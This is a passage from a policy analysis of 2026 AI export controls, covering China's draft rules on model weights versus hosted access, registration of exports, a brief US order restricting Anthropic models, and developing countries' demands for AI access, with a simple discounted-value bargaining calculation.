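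The draft thus controls access to model weights, which a supplier cannot take back, but not hosted access, which the supplier can end at any time. This gives Chinese companies a reason to sell hosted access and keep their weights. Under these rules, MOFCOM would not decide which foreign governments may use a hosted Chinese model.

### Control before release

China's draft export controls exclude public technology, which bears on the idea of pre-emptive fulfilment. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft would not by itself make companies stop using Chinese models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but its weights have been public since July, so a licence requirement could not restrict them. The ministries have accepted that their control ends at publication and have drafted rules for future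 models.

They could also control what an open-weight release leaves out. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list intermediate checkpoints, underlying source code and methods for training and running a model among the restricted core technologies. Most developers of open-weight models keep some of these private. A foreign laboratory could therefore have a Chinese model's weights while China could still withhold the methods needed to build the model's successor.

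The ministry promised an automatic licence for open-source releases, with approval more or less on filing. Such a licence would give the government no leverage over any particular recipient, but the government would learn of the release in advance and have a procedure it could later tighten.

If it did so, official reviews could add a delay of up to nine weeks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure for restricted technology. An exporter applies for a letter of intent before serious negotiations begin, and officials have up to 30 working days to decide. After signing the contract, the exporter applies for the permit itself, which can take another 15 working days.

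In the bargaining section's example, the recipient would have to wait four months for a free substitute, which made the promise of access worth 0.32, less than the 0.5 it would lose by accepting the restraint. If every substitute came nine weeks later, the promise would be worth about 0.48, and the recipient would be close to signing. But Chinese reviews would delay only Chinese releases, and Mistral would still publish models in France.

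China's draft would require government approval before release, even if officials nearly always granted it. The 2025 American plan left the decision to the developer.

The ministry also promised more help with the technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The help would cover capacity-building, shared technology and joint work on rules. This part of the Chinese policy is closest to an access bargain, since a state would qualify by joining. But the ministry mentioned no restraint that members would have to accept in return, so the promise resembles the American alliance offer more than the NPT.

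### Registration, and a flagship without weights

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any listed technology, and must also register exports it has already begun. The requirement covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing a technology for use abroad, and letting control of it pass to a foreign owner. MOFCOM can add other kinds of transaction. The company reports the recipient, country, purpose and expected price.

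Registration does not require the government's permission, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against confusing it with a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The rule on foreign owners came after Beijing forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots.

A week after the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, but Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post did not name any model versions, destinations or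 individual authorisations. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration began, so the new system had not stopped strong open releases.

The consultation closed on 15 November without an immediate final rule. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, still described the controls as proposed and defended them against foreign critics. Only registration had legal force. The automatic licences had only been promised, and Akin notes that the ministries had not published all the details of how they would work.

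Chinese companies began withholding weights or reducing their models' capabilities before any ban took effect. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, so users could not download or customise the full version. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

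Alibaba's decision fits the incentives in the draft, which would require a licence for the weights of a restricted model but not for hosted access to it. It also fits an ordinary commercial motive, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and earns more when customers have to use its model there. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more, but either way recipients lost a likely free substitute from one of the most popular families of open models.

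The weakened releases show that a company can publish a model without giving away everything it can do. If a developer removes hacking skills from the public version and keeps the stronger version private, users abroad get help with everyday work but not the tool their network defenders might most want. A government could still offer the stronger version on conditions, as long as outsiders could not easily restore the missing skills by retraining the public one.

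### The order to Anthropic

The United States has restricted access to hosted models more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its new Claude Fable 5 and a second model. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government described the order as a ban on foreign parties using the two models. FDD attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities. The Shenzhen bulletin of 6 July listed the order as withdrawn, so it lasted at most 24 days.

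The order shows that a government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model and restore their access within a month, without recovering anything from them. An access bargain depends on that power. But the Commerce Department was responding to a danger, not offering foreign governments access in return for a promise, so the episode gives little evidence of what they would have conceded to get the models back.

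Anyone negotiating for hosted access would have noticed how quickly it ended. In the worked example, staying ahead of the free models was worth 0.8 to a recipient state. If a government interrupted access for 24 days every year, that value would fall only to about 0.75, well above the 0.5 the recipient gave up through restraint. This calculation leaves out the risk that an interruption comes during a cyberattack, and the fear that the next one will be permanent. A recipient using AI for routine administration could probably tolerate an occasional suspension, but one relying on it for defence might prefer a weaker model of its own.

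The same administration that issued the order had promoted open models a year earlier as a way to win allies. The two policies are compatible if Washington thinks that models capable of serious hacking are different from the rest. China's draft makes a similar distinction. It bans the export of certain attack tools and restricts leading models, but still lets the ministry claim that the vast majority of AI technologies can go abroad.

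### What recipients still ask for

By 2026, governments without frontier models had been able to download capable models for about three years, since Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023. If free models had met the demand for access, those governments would probably have stopped asking for it or asked for different things.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. One of its seven themes was "democratising" AI resources, and the governments that endorsed its declaration noted a voluntary charter for spreading access to basic AI resources. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, none of which a published model supplies. Guterres speaks for the UN rather than for developing countries,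 although they make up most of its members.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. When the General Assembly created the dialogue the year before, it listed AI capacity in developing countries and the development of open models, data and software as separate subjects. Governments thus wanted open models to continue, but did not regard them as a substitute for building that capacity.

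The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, made similar demands before most of the free models existed. Its Havana declaration of September 2023 rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity that China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The demands for money, training and technology transfer have changed little since, despite the release of far better models.

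This supports the item-by-item comparison with Article IV, in which open weights supplied little of the help that poorer states had wanted, but it is not conclusive. Diplomats repeat old demands because they lose nothing by doing so, and a government may ask for data centres in public while its ministries are content with free models. The demands also predate the strongest releases, so their persistence may reflect the habits of UN drafting more than anything about AI.

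Recipients' actions are better evidence than their statements, and many recipients avoid relying on one supplier. In January 2025 India's technology minister announced that the government would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. That April the government chose Sarvam, an Indian start-up, to build a domestic model. Sarvam has since joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which Shivam reports was set up in March 2026 to develop open frontier models. India therefore has ties to Chinese weights, an American chip company and a domestic developer.

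Other governments have also backed models built on released weights. Singapore's national AI programme has based versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025, a state-backed university in the United Arab Emirates released a reasoning model built on Qwen. The Emirati government reached an agreement with Washington over American AI chips the same year.

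Hedging gives a state a better alternative if it refuses a bargain, but it also makes a demand for exclusivity harder to accept. A state that has built services on both American and Chinese models would lose money and expertise by promising to use only one side's technology. It could agree to admit inspectors or limit training without choosing a side, so it might give up less under an access bargain built around safety than under the American alliance offer.

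The October draft gave adopters of Chinese models another reason to hedge. Shivam writes that it could make future releases uncertain for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek or Qwen. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. He also thought it was unclear what the faster procedure for open-source models would mean in practice. Governments can keep the Chinese models they already have, but they now have to consider whether they will be able to get later ones.

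No leading state has made any of these governments choose between accepting restraint and going without a model, so their requests show only what they would like without conditions. Nobody yet knows how much inspection Kenya would accept for a data centre, or whether India would limit its training runs in return for reliable access to the best models. The leading states' conduct is also limited evidence of how they would bargain, because a government that encourages releases when it has no bargain in mind might behave differently if it were about to negotiate one.

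### Releases as payment

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposed exempting AI companies from antitrust law in exchange for scheduled open releases of their models. Antitrust law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, so an exemption would be valuable to companies that wanted to coordinate.

A company could earn the exemption only by releasing models it has not yet published. The proposal therefore depends, as China's draft does, on the fact that a model's weights can be traded only until they are released. But under the proposal the American government, acting for the public, would grant the exemption in return for openness from American companies, and other countries would get the models without promising anything in return, including restraint.

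A fixed schedule would still affect an access bargain, because recipients would know when each model was going to become free. For the recipient in the worked example, immediate access to a model that becomes free after T years is worth

(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ

With the discount rate ρ still at 0.1, immediate access is worth about 0.33 if the alternative is a four-month delay and about 0.95 if it is a one-year delay. The recipient would lose 0.5 by accepting permanent restraint, so it would sign only if the scheduled delay were longer than about six months and no other developer published an equally good model sooner.

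A long delay before a scheduled release would keep the United States' offer valuable and reassure recipients that they would eventually get the model, whatever happened to the bargain. Companies would have a reason to keep to the schedule, since the government could withdraw the exemption if they did not. The government would face a harder decision if a model due for release turned out to be very good at hacking. Postponing the release would protect the public and preserve something to trade, but recipients that had relied on the date would trust the next date less.
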